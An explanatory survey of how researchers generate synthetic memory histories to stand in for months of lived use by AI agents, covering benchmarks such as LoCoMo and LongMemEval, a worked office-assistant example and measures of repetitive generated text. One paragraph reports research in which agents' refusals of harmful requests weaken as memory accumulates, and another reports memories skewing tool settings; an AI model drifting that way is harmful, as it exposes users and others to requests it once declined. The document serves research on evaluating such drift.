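# Synthetic memory histories as substitutes for lived agent experience

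## What a synthetic memory history is and what it must reproduce

A synthetic memory history is a set of conversations, notes and event records written by a language model, which researchers load into an AI agent's memory in place of events the agent went through itself. An agent here is a large language model connected to software that lets it call tools, keep records and act for a user. Such an agent may behave differently after six months of use than on its first day, and researchers would like to study the later behaviour without waiting six months. The model that writes the history is the generator, and the agent whose memory researchers fill and whose behaviour they then measure is the target agent.

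### How an agent changes while its weights stay fixed

A language model's weights are the numbers that training sets. In most deployed agents they stay fixed after training, so the model itself starts every session from the same point. The memory store, a collection of text outside the weights, can change. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that changes its policy (the rule that leads from a situation to an action) by editing the library of skills in its memory, while the model stays the same.

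*DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026), a test of agent memory, includes an example of one turn of the cycle. In a January session, Morgan, a fictional startup CEO, mentions "still doing blue bottle if i'm out early enough", referring to a coffee shop. That line drops out of the text the model reads when the session ends, so a memory system has to write something down before then. In a common design, a model reads the transcript and picks out what may be useful later. It can keep the exchange nearly word for word, with its date, as an episodic record. It can also distil a note, such as "gets coffee at Blue Bottle when out early". Notes often draw on several episodes. In an example from *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a user corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the three records become one note about the user's preferred format.

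Months later Morgan is out early and asks the agent to order a small latte for pickup, without naming a café. The software turns the request into a search of the store. Usually it compares embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings, and it copies the few closest records into the prompt beside the request. The model now reads the preference and the request together and places the order at Blue Bottle. With an empty store, the same weights would have to guess a café or ask. (The match is an easy one, since request and record share the words "out early". Du points out that a user's message is often a poor search query: "Why did that crash?" calls for a log from two sessions ago, which may not resemble the question at all.)

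Du writes the cycle as two equations:

aₜ = π_θ(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t the agent receives an input x and takes an action a. The model π has weights θ, R retrieves from the store M, and g stands for the current goals. The writing step U takes the old store, the input, the action, any feedback o from the environment and any reward signal r, and returns the new store. A good U appends, but also summarises, merges duplicates, settles contradictions and deletes. Consolidation is the part of this step in which a model rewrites episodes into notes, or old notes into newer ones.

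The weights θ have no time index, so any lasting change has to pass through M. The agent's own action is one of the inputs to U, so what the agent did in March affects what its store holds in April, and therefore what it does in April. This loop is the main reason a history somebody else wrote might not substitute for one the agent lived through.

Changing the memory store alone can change how an agent behaves. Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, ran Claude Opus 5.5 through ten simulated days of conversation, about 130,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, under two conditions with the same fixed weights and the same conversations. In one, the model rewrote its memory every night from the day's transcript. In the other, the memory held the most recent turns that fit the size limit. Each history contained twelve facts about the user that never appeared as instructions. For example,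 one user only has fifteen minutes at a time, which comes out when they leave a plant half repotted. On new tasks similar to the original conversations, the agent acted on 64 percent of these facts with the nightly rewrite and 8 percent without it. On tasks of a different kind, it acted on 53 percent and 8 percent. Zou tested only three histories and the results varied a good deal between them, but the gap between the two conditions was far larger than that variation.

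### Why researchers write histories instead of waiting

The obvious reason to use a synthetic history is to save time. Studying an agent in its sixth month of real use takes six months per run, and changing the model or memory system means starting again. By then the developer may well have replaced the model. Zou's thirty runs, by contrast, cost about 1,990 dollars in calls to the agent's model. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents' reliability declines with use, reports over 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions on generated timelines.

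Real histories of the right length exist, but few outsiders can obtain them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had each been active for at least 90 days. The data was available only because 80 users requested their own records under European data protection law and then donated them. About 28 percent of the entries contained personal data as that law defines it. Developers can sample their own logs, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026), writing from inside OpenAI in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, say laboratories usually cannot share private conversations with outside researchers.

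The third reason is control, which would matter even if lived histories were easy to obtain. In logs from real use, longer histories also tend to contain more contradictions, near-duplicates and changes of plan. Zhu and colleagues can separately lengthen the timeline, add facts that compete with the right one, or raise the number of times a value changes, while keeping the same material where possible. They also know the right answer at every checkpoint, because the program that lays out the timeline computes it. *CUPID* (2025), a test of whether models learn a user's preferences from past sessions, uses generated sessions rather than human ones for similar reasons, but acknowledges that they may not represent how real users behave. Rathi and colleagues acknowledge much the same limitation for writing styles, languages and patterns of interaction.

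### Four places a history can come from

It helps to ask who produced each side of the old conversations.

| Source of history | User's side | Agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Lived | A real user | The target agent |
| Replayed from real logs | A real user | Whichever model was in use then |
| Self-played | A simulated user | The target agent |
| Synthetic | The generator | The generator |

Lived histories are the standard for synthetic ones, and the donated ChatGPT entries are a trace of them. Researchers can also recruit people and wait for their histories to build up. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used a purpose-built website on which each participant held one continuous conversation with GPT-4.1 Mini. However, the model read the whole conversation each time and had no separate store to write to or search.

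Replay takes real logs and has another model continue them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) cuts ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message and has an unreleased model write the next reply. *ContextEcho* (2026) uses 57 coding sessions from 29 donors to measure how a model's manner drifts over long sessions. In replay the user's messages are real, but the assistant's earlier turns may come from a different model, which makes them off-policy for the model under test. Text is on-policy when the model itself produced it in that interaction.

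Self-play reverses this arrangement. *AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) sets a simulated user's profile, a schedule of changes in that user's life, and the opening line of each session, then lets each assistant write its own replies. *EvalMem* (2026) describes a similar set-up, but sends its test questions through a read-only channel so that they do not become memories. Rathi and colleagues also write only the user's messages, 3,400 to 5,128 per fictional person, reasoning that each agent would answer differently. Self-play avoids the months that lived experience would take, but it does not save computation, because the target agent still has to process every session.

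A synthetic history is made without the target agent. *MemoryForge* (2026) starts from a short description of a person and generates a lifetime of memories that might have produced such a person. Some studies fit more than one row of the table. Zou's conversations came partly from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories with both sides already written, and partly from Claude Opus 5.5 acting as generator. But the target agent wrote all the notes in the rewrite conditions. If a history includes notes, one has to identify the source of the episodes and the source of the notes separately.

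### The substitution claim

Take a target agent, a kind of user and a period of, say, six months. If the agent lives through the period it ends with a store L. If researchers load a synthetic history it ends with a store S. They then give it probes, fixed test tasks that come after the memory is full. A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so its response to a probe is a distribution: it refuses so often, asks a question so often, picks the cheaper option so often. The claim that S can stand in for L is that, for every probe q in a stated set Q,

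d( P(behaviour | q, S), P(behaviour | q, L) ) ≤ ε

where d is a measure of difference, such as the gap between two refusal rates, and ε is a margin that the researchers fix beforehand. The claim covers nothing outside Q. A history could pass on restaurant orders and fail on how bluntly the agent criticises a business plan.

S can't be required to contain the same text as L, because L has no single text. Two copies of an agent that served similar users for the same six months would store different words, so P has to average over many possible histories on both sides. It would be odd to require a substitute to match lived histories more closely than they match each other. How much lived histories differ over months is unknown, but Zou's figure of 64 percent had a standard deviation of 21 points across three histories built to the same recipe. Some of that spread comes from having only twelve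 facts in each history, but a researcher with three histories could still easily miss a ten-point fault in a substitute.

Williams and colleagues provide a quantitative example of this kind of claim. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in various ways per 100,000 turns, and froze the forecasts before looking at the rates measured in real use. Most forecasts across three releases fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate, which is a loose but explicit margin. They tested single replies to real conversations with no memory store involved, so the result is not direct evidence about synthetic histories.

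The exact wording of some records may still matter. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that the more a new task resembles the task in a retrieved record, the more the agent's output resembles the output in that record. If this also holds for long histories, the records that the probes are likely to retrieve deserve more careful wording than the rest.

### Recall use and behavioural use

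Most tests of agent memory require less than this. *Learning on the Job* (2026) observes that evaluation has centred on recall, with benchmarks such as LongMemEval and LoCoMo testing whether an agent can recover an earlier fact from a long interaction. A history for such a test needs only the fact and enough other text, of almost any kind, to make the fact hard to find. Zou mixed sessions from several LongMemEval users into one ten-day history and left out the questions about time, because the mixing had broken the timelines. This is a reasonable way to test recall, but it does not produce a believable record of ten days in one person's life.

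A direct question also shows the agent what to recall. Rathi and colleagues note that an agent asked "What messaging platform does the team use?" learns that such a fact exists and is wanted, while an agent told to post an update in the team's channel does not. They kept a task only if a model passed it in two runs with the relevant messages supplied and failed it in two runs without them. Zhu and colleagues posed the same probes as questions and as requests for work that depended on the remembered value. Accuracy was lower for the requests across the memory systems and scenarios they tried, and most of the failed replies still looked complete.

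Tasks like these have a right answer that someone can trace to a particular message, but a lived history may also affect behaviour when nobody asks for a memory and none is needed. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or care about cost, and then set them tasks to which the traits did not apply. The memories shifted the settings the agents chose when calling tools. Across eight models, the rate of degraded settings was between 0.38 and 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. The 105 scenarios were refined to provoke the effect, so these rates are probably well above what ordinary use would give. Still, they mean that the chat around the planted facts cannot be treated as padding, because a generator that makes every user a little too patient could change what the agent does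 without changing its recall scores.

The same influence may affect safety behaviour. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examines agents whose refusals of harmful requests weaken as they accumulate experience in memory. One of its experiments used past experiences written by hand, and another simulated full interactions between agent and user. A test that checked only whether the agent could recite its history would not detect the weakened refusals.

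### Where the claim can fail

The text of a synthetic memory history can be wrong because it is too uniform, too polished, or too much in the generator's own voice. The structure of events can also be wrong, including what happens to the user, how often, in what order, and how much of it has no later consequence. A history can have either fault without the other. For example, a generator could imitate a person's typing perfectly but still write a history in which every conversation matters.

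A synthetic history must also reproduce the state of the memory store after loading, because the same conversations can produce very different stores. Zhu and colleagues tested two kinds of memory on the same fifty-session timelines, with GPT-4o-mini writing the entries. A memory that repeatedly consolidated itself had lost 88 percent of the planted facts by the end, while one that kept the raw history had lost none. Stores built through real use also depend on how their entries were written. Dash and colleagues examined donated conversations that had each produced at least one memory. About one turn in eleven led to an entry, and 96 percent of the entries appeared without any detected request from the user. A generator that writes entries directly therefore has to imitate the system's choices about what to record and keep, as well as the user's behavior.

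The last thing a synthetic history must reproduce is the agent's relation to the text. In a synthetic history, the target agent reads replies under its own name that it never gave and might not have given. Cheng and colleagues found that their ranking of memory designs changed when the designs processed GPT-4.1's conversations instead of their own. An agent may also notice that something is wrong. In one run, Zou corrupted 40 percent of the turns with text from *Moby-Dick*, and the memory ended up with 112 notes marking content as corrupted, although no instruction had mentioned corruption. When Zou instead replaced details with plausible false ones, there was one such note, and the agent later treated many of the false details as fact.

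Faults in different parts can also offset each other. Williams and colleagues split their forecast error into the share from using older conversations and the share from an imperfect copy of the software environment, and they note that the two can partly cancel. A synthetic history with bland text and an overeventful plot could likewise match a lived one on the chosen probes by luck, then fail to match it on the next set.

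## How a language model writes months of history

In most published methods, the generator first invents a person, then a series of events in that person's life, and then conversations in which those events come up. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee et al., 2024) set this pattern with LoCoMo, a collection of chats between pairs of simulated people that run over several months. Later projects have started with the tests, added layers of planning, or written files alongside the chat, but most still follow some version of these seven steps.

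| Step | Input | Output | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sample a persona | A pool of short descriptions | A profile with job, habits, relationships and tools | A profile too thin to settle what the person would do |
| 2. Write a timeline | Profile, start date, end date | Dated events, with links from cause to effect | Repeated events, or effects that come before their causes |
| 3. Plan the sessions | Timeline, earlier plans | A date, a reason for contact and facts to mention | A plot point that turns up twice or at the wrong stage |
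| 4. Write both sides | Session plan, profile, summary of earlier sessions | A transcript | References to things that never happened |
| 5. Derive notes | Transcript, existing notes | New, revised and deleted notes | Missing facts and wrong deletions |
| 6. Check consistency | Everything so far | A corrected or rejected history | Contradictions that slip through |
| 7. Attach timestamps and metadata | Transcripts and notes in order | Records that a memory store can accept | Text that contradicts its own date |

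The last column gathers errors that developers report or write rules against. Counts exist for only a few of them.

### A person and five events

An invented example illustrates the steps. Suppose researchers want to know how an office-assistant agent with access to email, a calendar and suppliers' order pages behaves after 180 days with one user. The days run from Monday 5 January to Friday 3 July 2026. The user is Dorota Klimek, who manages the office of a forty-person architecture practice in Leeds. She types fast, skips capital letters, and uses the assistant for emails, room bookings and orders.

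For LoCoMo, Maharana and colleagues took personas of four or five sentences from an older dataset and had GPT-3.5 expand them with goals, past experiences, daily habits and relationships. Some projects also change the person to suit the test. For *DyadMem*, a benchmark of how an assistant learns to work with one particular user, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each persona as a "power user" who delegates everyday tasks, sets long-term rules for the assistant and asks its opinion before acting. This gives a memory system plenty to store, but it leaves out people who use an assistant only a couple of times a week for small tasks such as fixing a sentence. Given what Dabas and colleagues found about irrelevant user traits, histories of heavy delegators could also change an assistant's behaviour on tasks that have nothing to do with delegation, though nobody has tested this.

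Next, a model wrote up to 25 dated events for each LoCoMo speaker, spread over 6 to 12 months, with links to show which event led to which. For example, a speaker gets a dog and later arranges for it to play with the neighbour's. The model wrote three events at a time, using each batch as input for the next, as a compromise between running time and a coherent timeline.

Dorota's timeline has five events. The right-hand column shows what each one does for a test that the researchers have already written.

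| Date | Event | Use in the later test |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Dorota takes over lunch for the monthly partners' meeting and orders from Farrow's, a nearby deli | An out-of-date answer |
| 20 February | The practice wins a contract to design a school | None |
| 25 March | Farrow's delivers forty minutes late, and Dorota switches to Olive & Rye | A more recent out-of-date answer |
| 5 May | Paul, the finance director, asks to approve any order over £150 in advance | A condition the agent must remember |
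| 3 June | Olive & Rye stops taking orders for fewer than 20 people, and Dorota switches to Kettle Lane at £14 a head | The right caterer, and the price |

The test is a message on Monday 6 July: "can you sort lunch for thursday's partners' meeting? twelve of us". A good assistant works out that lunch from Kettle Lane will cost £168, which is over Paul's £150 limit, and asks him for approval before ordering. The lunch is for twelve because lunch for ten would cost £140 and would not need approval. The history includes the price and the limit because the assistant has to combine them with the number of people. It includes Farrow's and Olive & Rye as wrong answers that a forgetful agent might give. Without the test, only the school contract would be in the timeline.

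### Starting from the test

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built each history in *LongMemEval* around a single question. They began with a list of 164 user attributes, in areas such as belongings, lifestyle and life events. A model wrote a paragraph of background about one attribute and proposed some questions. Human experts filtered and rewrote all the questions, then broke each answer into the statements needed to reach it. In one example, the question is how many hours someone works in a peak week, so one session has to reveal that a normal week is 40 hours and another that peak weeks add 10.

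Two models then held a conversation for each statement, one as the user and the other as the assistant. The model playing the user had to reveal its fact indirectly. For instance, a user who bought a car last month might ask for help with car insurance. After people had checked and edited these evidence sessions, the pipeline placed them at random among unrelated sessions and gave every session a plausible date. The unrelated sessions came from other simulated chats and from two public collections of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and UltraChat.

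A history made this way can be any length, because filler is easy to produce, but it has no timeline like LoCoMo's. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond a Million Tokens* that histories stitched together from different users' sessions change subject abruptly, which makes the relevant parts easy to separate from the rest. Any impression the target agent forms of its user is also based on many different people.

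Cheng and colleagues also start from questions in AMemGym, but use them to design one life. For each simulated user, a model writes ten questions whose best answers depend on that person's circumstances. It lists what an assistant would need to know to answer them, and merges the lists into a schema

Σ = {(s₁, V₁), …, (s_M, V_M)}

where each s is a fact about the user and V is the set of values it can take. The user's state in any period is one value for every s. The model plans how the state changes from period to period, writes a life event to account for each change, and then writes opening messages that let the current values slip out. For Dorota, s₁ would be the current caterer and V₁ would hold the three names. The late delivery in March is in her timeline because something had to move s₁ from Farrow's to Olive & Rye.

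This means the researchers know the right answer at every point. The base version has ten periods of change, two facts behind each question and four conversation turns for each disclosure. Human annotators checked 200 sampled cases to see whether the conversations conveyed the intended facts, and the average score was 99.1 percent.

That score is a strength in a benchmark, because researchers can't fairly test an agent on a fact it never received. In a lived history, though, users may leave facts out. The real Dorota might place her June order on Kettle Lane's website and never mention it. Her assistant would then go back to Olive & Rye in July, and researchers studying how a six-month-old assistant behaves would want to see that mistake. Histories with near-perfect disclosure probably make agents look better informed than they would be in use, but no measurement from these projects shows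 by how much.

Even pipelines that write the story first add material to it for the tests. Tavakoli and colleagues found that their plans might not sufficiently test settling contradictions, updating facts and following standing instructions, so GPT-4.1 went back over each stage of the story and inserted three extra points aimed at those abilities. Tao and colleagues require one kind of fact to change twice, from A to B to C, so that whoever writes the questions later has a wrong answer close to the current one. Dorota's three caterers are an example. In DolphinBench, Rathi and colleagues proposed tests only after the history existed, using a record of which message introduced or changed which fact, but the plans had already specified what facts each event should establish.

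### Planning more than one prompt can hold

LoCoMo's list of 25 events is enough for a few dozen short chats. Tavakoli and colleagues needed conversations of up to 10 million tokens for their benchmark, BEAM, so they nested the plans. Each conversation starts from a seed: a subject, a user profile, relatives and friends with plausible age gaps, a time span, and 15 to 20 narratives, such as career progress. A model uses the seed to write a plan divided into stages, each made up of dated points. One plan covers a conversation of up to a million tokens.

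For a 10-million-token history, the model writes ten interlocking plans. In some conversations, each plan picks up where the last one ended. In others, the model divides a single story into ten parts, so that a trip abroad gets three plans for preparation, five for travel and two for looking back. The user's parents stay the same throughout, while new acquaintances appear gradually. When the model writes each plan, it receives a summary of the earlier plans and the seeds of the later ones, so the user can reserve tickets for the correct dates of a later trip.

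That view of the future prevents many contradictions, but no real user has it. Dorota might book a room in April for a client who cancels in May, and a planner that already has the events of May has little reason to include the April booking. Tao and colleagues address this by adding cancelled plans to the list of changes that a story may have to include.

DolphinBench plans in stages, from several years down to quarters, weeks, and single conversations. For each conversation, the plan gives a date, the person's reason for contacting the agent, and what they ask for or share. Rathi and colleagues plan everyday exchanges along with the main events. The example needs everyday exchanges too, because its 180 days contain 130 weekdays. If Dorota uses her assistant on every one of them, five sessions can cover the events in her timeline, and the planner has to fill the other 125.

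### Writing the conversation

In LoCoMo, each speaker is a model with its own memory. To write the session at time tₖ₊₁, it receives the persona, a running summary of past sessions, a few retrieved facts from earlier turns, the conversation so far, and the events

{ e : tₖ < tₑ < tₖ₊₁ }

which are the things that have happened to that speaker since the last session. The summary keeps the prompt short, but details can drop out of it, and a speaker who no longer has a detail can contradict it.

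Tavakoli and colleagues first use a model to write all the user's questions for one stage of a plan. It writes them in small batches because a model that saw the whole stage at once tended to repeat itself. A second step generates the assistant's replies. After each reply, the system checks separately whether the assistant asked a question that the user should answer and whether the user would naturally ask something more. Each kind of exchange can happen at most twice before the conversation moves on, to prevent endless loops.

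Tao and colleagues have the generator write a whole history as one continuous conversation, which a program later cuts into sessions. Their prompt, which is several pages long, forbids common faults in such text, including invented references to earlier conversations, assistants that claim to have eaten lunch, and replies that always offer sympathy, then advice, then a question. The speakers must strictly alternate, and most of the user's messages should be a single sentence of 8 to 20 words. About 15 percent of the turns should be chitchat, which must contain nothing worth remembering.

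Requiring user and assistant messages to alternate makes the text easy for software to process. But people using chat software sometimes send a correction before the reply arrives, or give up and come back the next day with something else. Under this rule, a user with several things to say has to put them all in one message. The rule also leaves little room for the assistant to send unprompted reminders, although the users described in the rewritten personas expect it to follow up on its own initiative. A target agent with this history would have hardly any record of users sending consecutive messages or of an assistant following up unprompted.

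The prompt also rules out crime, addiction, self-harm and other risky subjects, and allows tension only from ordinary matters such as schedules and budgets. This is sensible for a public dataset, but because the user never makes a harmful request, researchers can't use these histories as they stand to study whether an agent's refusals of such requests weaken over months.

The plan for Dorota's session on 3 June is short. She has changed caterer, the new one charges £14 a head, and both facts should come up in passing. She pastes in an email to the partners and asks for a shorter version. The assistant cuts it to four lines and asks which room the meeting is in. "oh yeah, boardroom," she writes. "and say lunch is kettle lane now, olive & rye won't do under 20 people any more. 14 quid a head so not bad". The assistant adds the room and the caterer to the email. Dorota complains about the heat,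 the assistant agrees that the forecast looks no better, and the session ends.

Almost every detail here serves a purpose. The request for a shorter email gives her a reason to mention lunch without announcing it as a fact. The price is a little forced, since the partners don't need it and the assistant won't need it until July. The mention of the heat is chitchat to fill the quota.

### Notes, checks and dates

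The generator derives a note from this session: "Partners' meeting lunches: Kettle Lane, £14 a head, from 3 June 2026. Replaces Olive & Rye." The transcript stays in the store as an episodic record. The note is accurate and is enough for the agent to pass the July test, but it leaves out why Dorota switched. If 22 people come to a meeting in September, Olive & Rye is possible again, and the agent could learn that only from the episodic record.

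It is harder to decide how many notes a history should have. Tao and colleagues extracted memories turn by turn from the finished dialogue, and human reviewers corrected them. One history they display has 358 turns and 324 memory entries, nearly one per turn. In the donated ChatGPT conversations that Dash and colleagues studied, about one turn in eleven produced an entry. The two studies may count turns differently, and Tao and colleagues' entries serve as a benchmark answer key, which is meant to be exhaustive. Still, a target agent given the full key as its synthetic history would have a memory store perhaps ten times as dense as the one ChatGPT kept.

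The 20 models that Tao and colleagues tested also wrote far fewer notes than the key contains, with a median of about 75 entries by the end of a history, compared with about 324 in the key. In a separate test of updating, around four in five of the models' deletions were wrong. A store that the target agent wrote for itself would probably have similar gaps and damage, while one that came from the corrected key would have almost none.

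Checking takes a lot of human work. Annotators changed nearly 15 percent of the turns in LoCoMo to remove contradictions and make the chats match the timelines. GPT-3.5 wrote those chats, so a current model might need less correction, but the later projects don't report a comparable figure. For *DyadMem*, nine people worked full time for two months and rejected 935 of 4,000 histories. Errors still get through, and Rathi and colleagues cite an independent audit that found wrong answers to 99 of 1,540 LoCoMo questions. They did not conduct the audit, but they work for Mem0, which sells a memory system, and were presenting a rival benchmark. Such checks also favour tidy histories. Tao and colleagues, for example, do not let a user's "grandma" become "nana" later.

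Timestamps are usually added last, so the text can contradict them. In *DyadMem*, a program assigns the time of each message, so the generator has to avoid any line that implies a particular hour. It may write that the user hasn't eaten anything proper today, but not that the user hasn't had dinner yet. It also can't include events that would take longer than the session, such as a parcel arriving. LongMemEval reports that models tend to mention dates too formally, and its editors rewrote those lines. Dorota's session needs a date and time, an identifier, and a link from the note back to the transcript. It should also have a record of the tool call if the assistant sent the email itself.

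### Files as well as chat

An office assistant's past includes records in apps as well as conversations. If Dorota changed caterer, there should be an order confirmation in her inbox and a new line in the catering budget. Rathi and colleagues therefore update the simulated apps before generating the messages. A model specifies the tool calls, such as a change to a calendar entry, and the pipeline runs them in date order. The model that writes the user's messages then receives the resulting records, so it can refer to them correctly.

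*Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) generates a whole synthetic computer. The pipeline expands a persona into a profile that includes how tidy the person is, how they name files and whether they keep attachments. The main example is Margaret Forsythe, a financial adviser in Denver. From her profile, a model plans a list of files, each with a date, an origin and links to the files it draws on. A spreadsheet of investment returns from January 2025 uses figures from a report she downloaded five days earlier, and her later financial models build on the spreadsheet. The pipeline then creates each file after the files it draws on, so the first version of a document is available when the second is written. It tries to fetch public documents, like the report, from the web rather than inventing them.

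After that, an agent works as Margaret for a simulated month. Another agent has set her goals and created colleagues and clients, some of whom hold files that she has to ask for. The working agent makes a plan each week and carries it out in a separate session for each day, starting from the previous day's log and files. A run takes over eight hours and more than 2,000 turns on average. The history before that month is synthetic. The month is closer to self-play, except that the agent plays the user rather than the user's assistant.

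Some of the errors in the history are deliberate tests of the agent. A client's account statements contain a discrepancy of 1.7 percent that it has to notice, and a junior colleague mixes up units on purpose. Other errors look accidental. The log for 7 January puts the meeting to review the client's investment policy on 29 January, but sets the target date for the first draft a day later, on the 30th. Real offices make such mistakes too, but here a mistake has consequences only if a later session happens to pick it up.

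### How much history this makes

LoCoMo comes in two sizes, and papers that cite it don't always specify which. The first paper, from February 2024, describes 50 conversations with an average of 300 turns and 9,000 tokens, over up to 35 sessions. The version published at the ACL conference that August gives an average of 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, over up to 32 sessions. The later release contains only the ten longest conversations. *AMA* (2026), which uses that release, reports an average of 27.2 sessions per conversation.

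| Collection | Number of histories | Size of one history |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, first paper | 50 | About 9,000 tokens |
| LoCoMo, later release | 10 | About 16,000 tokens |
| LongMemEval | One for each of 500 questions | About 115,000 tokens, or 1.5 million in the long version |
| BEAM | 100 | 100,000 to 10 million tokens |
| AMemGym | 20 users | Over 128,000 tokens of context, or over 512,000 in the harder version |
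| DolphinBench | 3 | About 500,000 tokens, user's messages only |
| DyadMem | 3,065 | About 17 sessions |
| Synthetic Computers at Scale | 1,000 | About 112 files, and 197 after the simulated month |

The number of months a history covers is a poor guide to how much it contains. A LoCoMo pair has 27 sessions over 6 to 12 months, or one every week or two. Their whole conversation is about an eighth as long as a single day in Zou's simulation. At Zou's daily rate, Dorota's 180 days would come to about 23 million tokens, more than twice the length of the longest conversations in BEAM. She may well use her assistant much less, but a researcher has to choose a rate, and that choice affects how many records the agent must choose among when it searches its store.

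The simulated users also differ in how much they write. Based on its totals, DolphinBench averages roughly 100 to 150 tokens per message, while Tao and colleagues ask for 8 to 20 words in most messages, or perhaps 10 to 30 tokens. Real office workers may write messages of either length, depending on what they paste in. If a memory system stores each message as one record, message length affects how much text each search returns.

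## Why the generated text all sounds alike

Generators reuse a few patterns, so developers have to forbid formulaic replies, as Tao and colleagues do for *DyadMem*. In a history of several hundred sessions, each pattern can recur hundreds of times. Real users and agents also repeat themselves, but their patterns vary from one to another.

### Where the sameness comes from

A language model first learns to predict text from a large, mixed collection. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions and give answers that people like. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of variety through the steps of this stage in Olmo 3, an open family of models with published intermediate versions. They had each version answer every prompt 16 times, across 15 tasks, and measured how much the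 answers differed in meaning. In the line of versions that became the ordinary chat model, training on example answers removed 38 percent of the base model's diversity. Training on preferences between pairs of answers removed another 23 percent, and reinforcement learning 5 percent, which left about a third. In a second line, whose example answers came from only two other models, training on them removed 62 percent.

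Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, which are not worth keeping. In creative writing, however, the chat model's stories beat the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons, while the effective number of different stories among 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A developer who picks the generator that writes the best single session may therefore get one that keeps writing much the same session. These models had only 7 billion weights, and larger ones may lose more variety or less.

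Human raters may contribute to the sameness of generated text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they tend to favour answers that are already likely under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Training on their choices then shifts more probability to those answers. Suppose a base model gives one plot a probability of 50 percent and ten others 5 percent each. If training squared these probabilities and rescaled them to sum to one, the first plot's probability would rise to about 91 percent.

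Finished models often give similar answers when asked the same open-ended question repeatedly. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared their embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. For 79 percent of model-prompt pairs, the average similarity among the answers was above 0.8. Randomly paired answers from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

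Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this contrast exaggerates the effect. They found a similar average, 0.805, in newer models. But answers to different prompts have no topic or format in common, so they would score low whoever wrote them. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. The original study's pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these did, so some excess sameness remains. Nobody knows how the models' sameness compares with people's, because neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

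The same figures show how much a shared prompt matters, which is a problem for a pipeline that reuses one template for every session and changes only the date, the plan and a few facts. Those changes should make the sessions less alike than repeated answers to one prompt, but nobody seems to have measured how much less. Long instructions may make the problem worse. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, found that the longer a prompt was, the less difference the detail in a persona made to the answer. The correlation was moderate, at 0.36, but the *DyadMem* prompt is several pages long.

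The generator also writes every part of a fully synthetic history, including the notes, whereas a lived history has at least two authors. Something similar can happen in live tests. In *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents over several sessions, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B plays the user in every run and is also one of the assistants tested. When it fills both roles, the same weights produce both sides of the conversation. Merin and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users do not always behave realistically.

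### Measuring sameness

Six invented messages to Dorota's office assistant show how the usual measures work. The three in set A use one template for three requests:

- could you please book the boardroom for thursday
- could you please order the lunch for thursday
- could you please cancel the taxi for thursday

Set B makes one request in three ways:

- book the boardroom for thursday
- need our big meeting room thurs
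- can you reserve upstairs, 9 july

A *distinct n-gram* score divides the number of different runs of n words by the total number of such runs. Set A has 21 two-word runs, and 15 of them are different, so it scores 15/21, or 0.71. Set B has 14, all different, so it scores 1.

A *compression ratio* is the size of a text divided by its size after software has replaced repeated stretches with short references. Real compressors work on characters, but counting words illustrates the principle. The first message in set A needs all eight words. Each of the others needs five symbols, because one reference replaces "could you please" and another replaces "for thursday". The ratio is 24/(8 + 5 + 5), or 1.33. Nothing repeats in set B, so its ratio is 1.

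*Mean pairwise similarity* turns each message into a vector and averages, over all pairs,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If the vectors are simple word counts, any two messages in set A share six of their eight words, so their similarity is 6/(√8 × √8), or 0.75. In set B the similarity is 0. Researchers normally use embeddings instead, which would place the messages in set B closer together because their meanings are close.

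Finally, someone can label what each message asks for and compute the *effective number* of requests,

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of messages with label i. Set A has three and set B has one. The formula also discounts rare kinds. If 80 of 100 sessions ask for a shorter email, 10 for a room and 10 for an order, a plain count gives three kinds of request, but N is only 1.9.

| Measure | Set A | Set B | What it misses |
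|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct two-word runs (higher is more varied) | 0.71 | 1.00 | The same content in new words |
| Compression ratio (lower is more varied) | 1.33 | 1.00 | The same content in new words |
| Mean similarity of word counts (lower is more varied) | 0.75 | 0 | Synonyms, unless embeddings replace the counts |
| Effective number of requests (higher is more varied) | 3 | 1 | Repeated wording, and anything the labels leave out |

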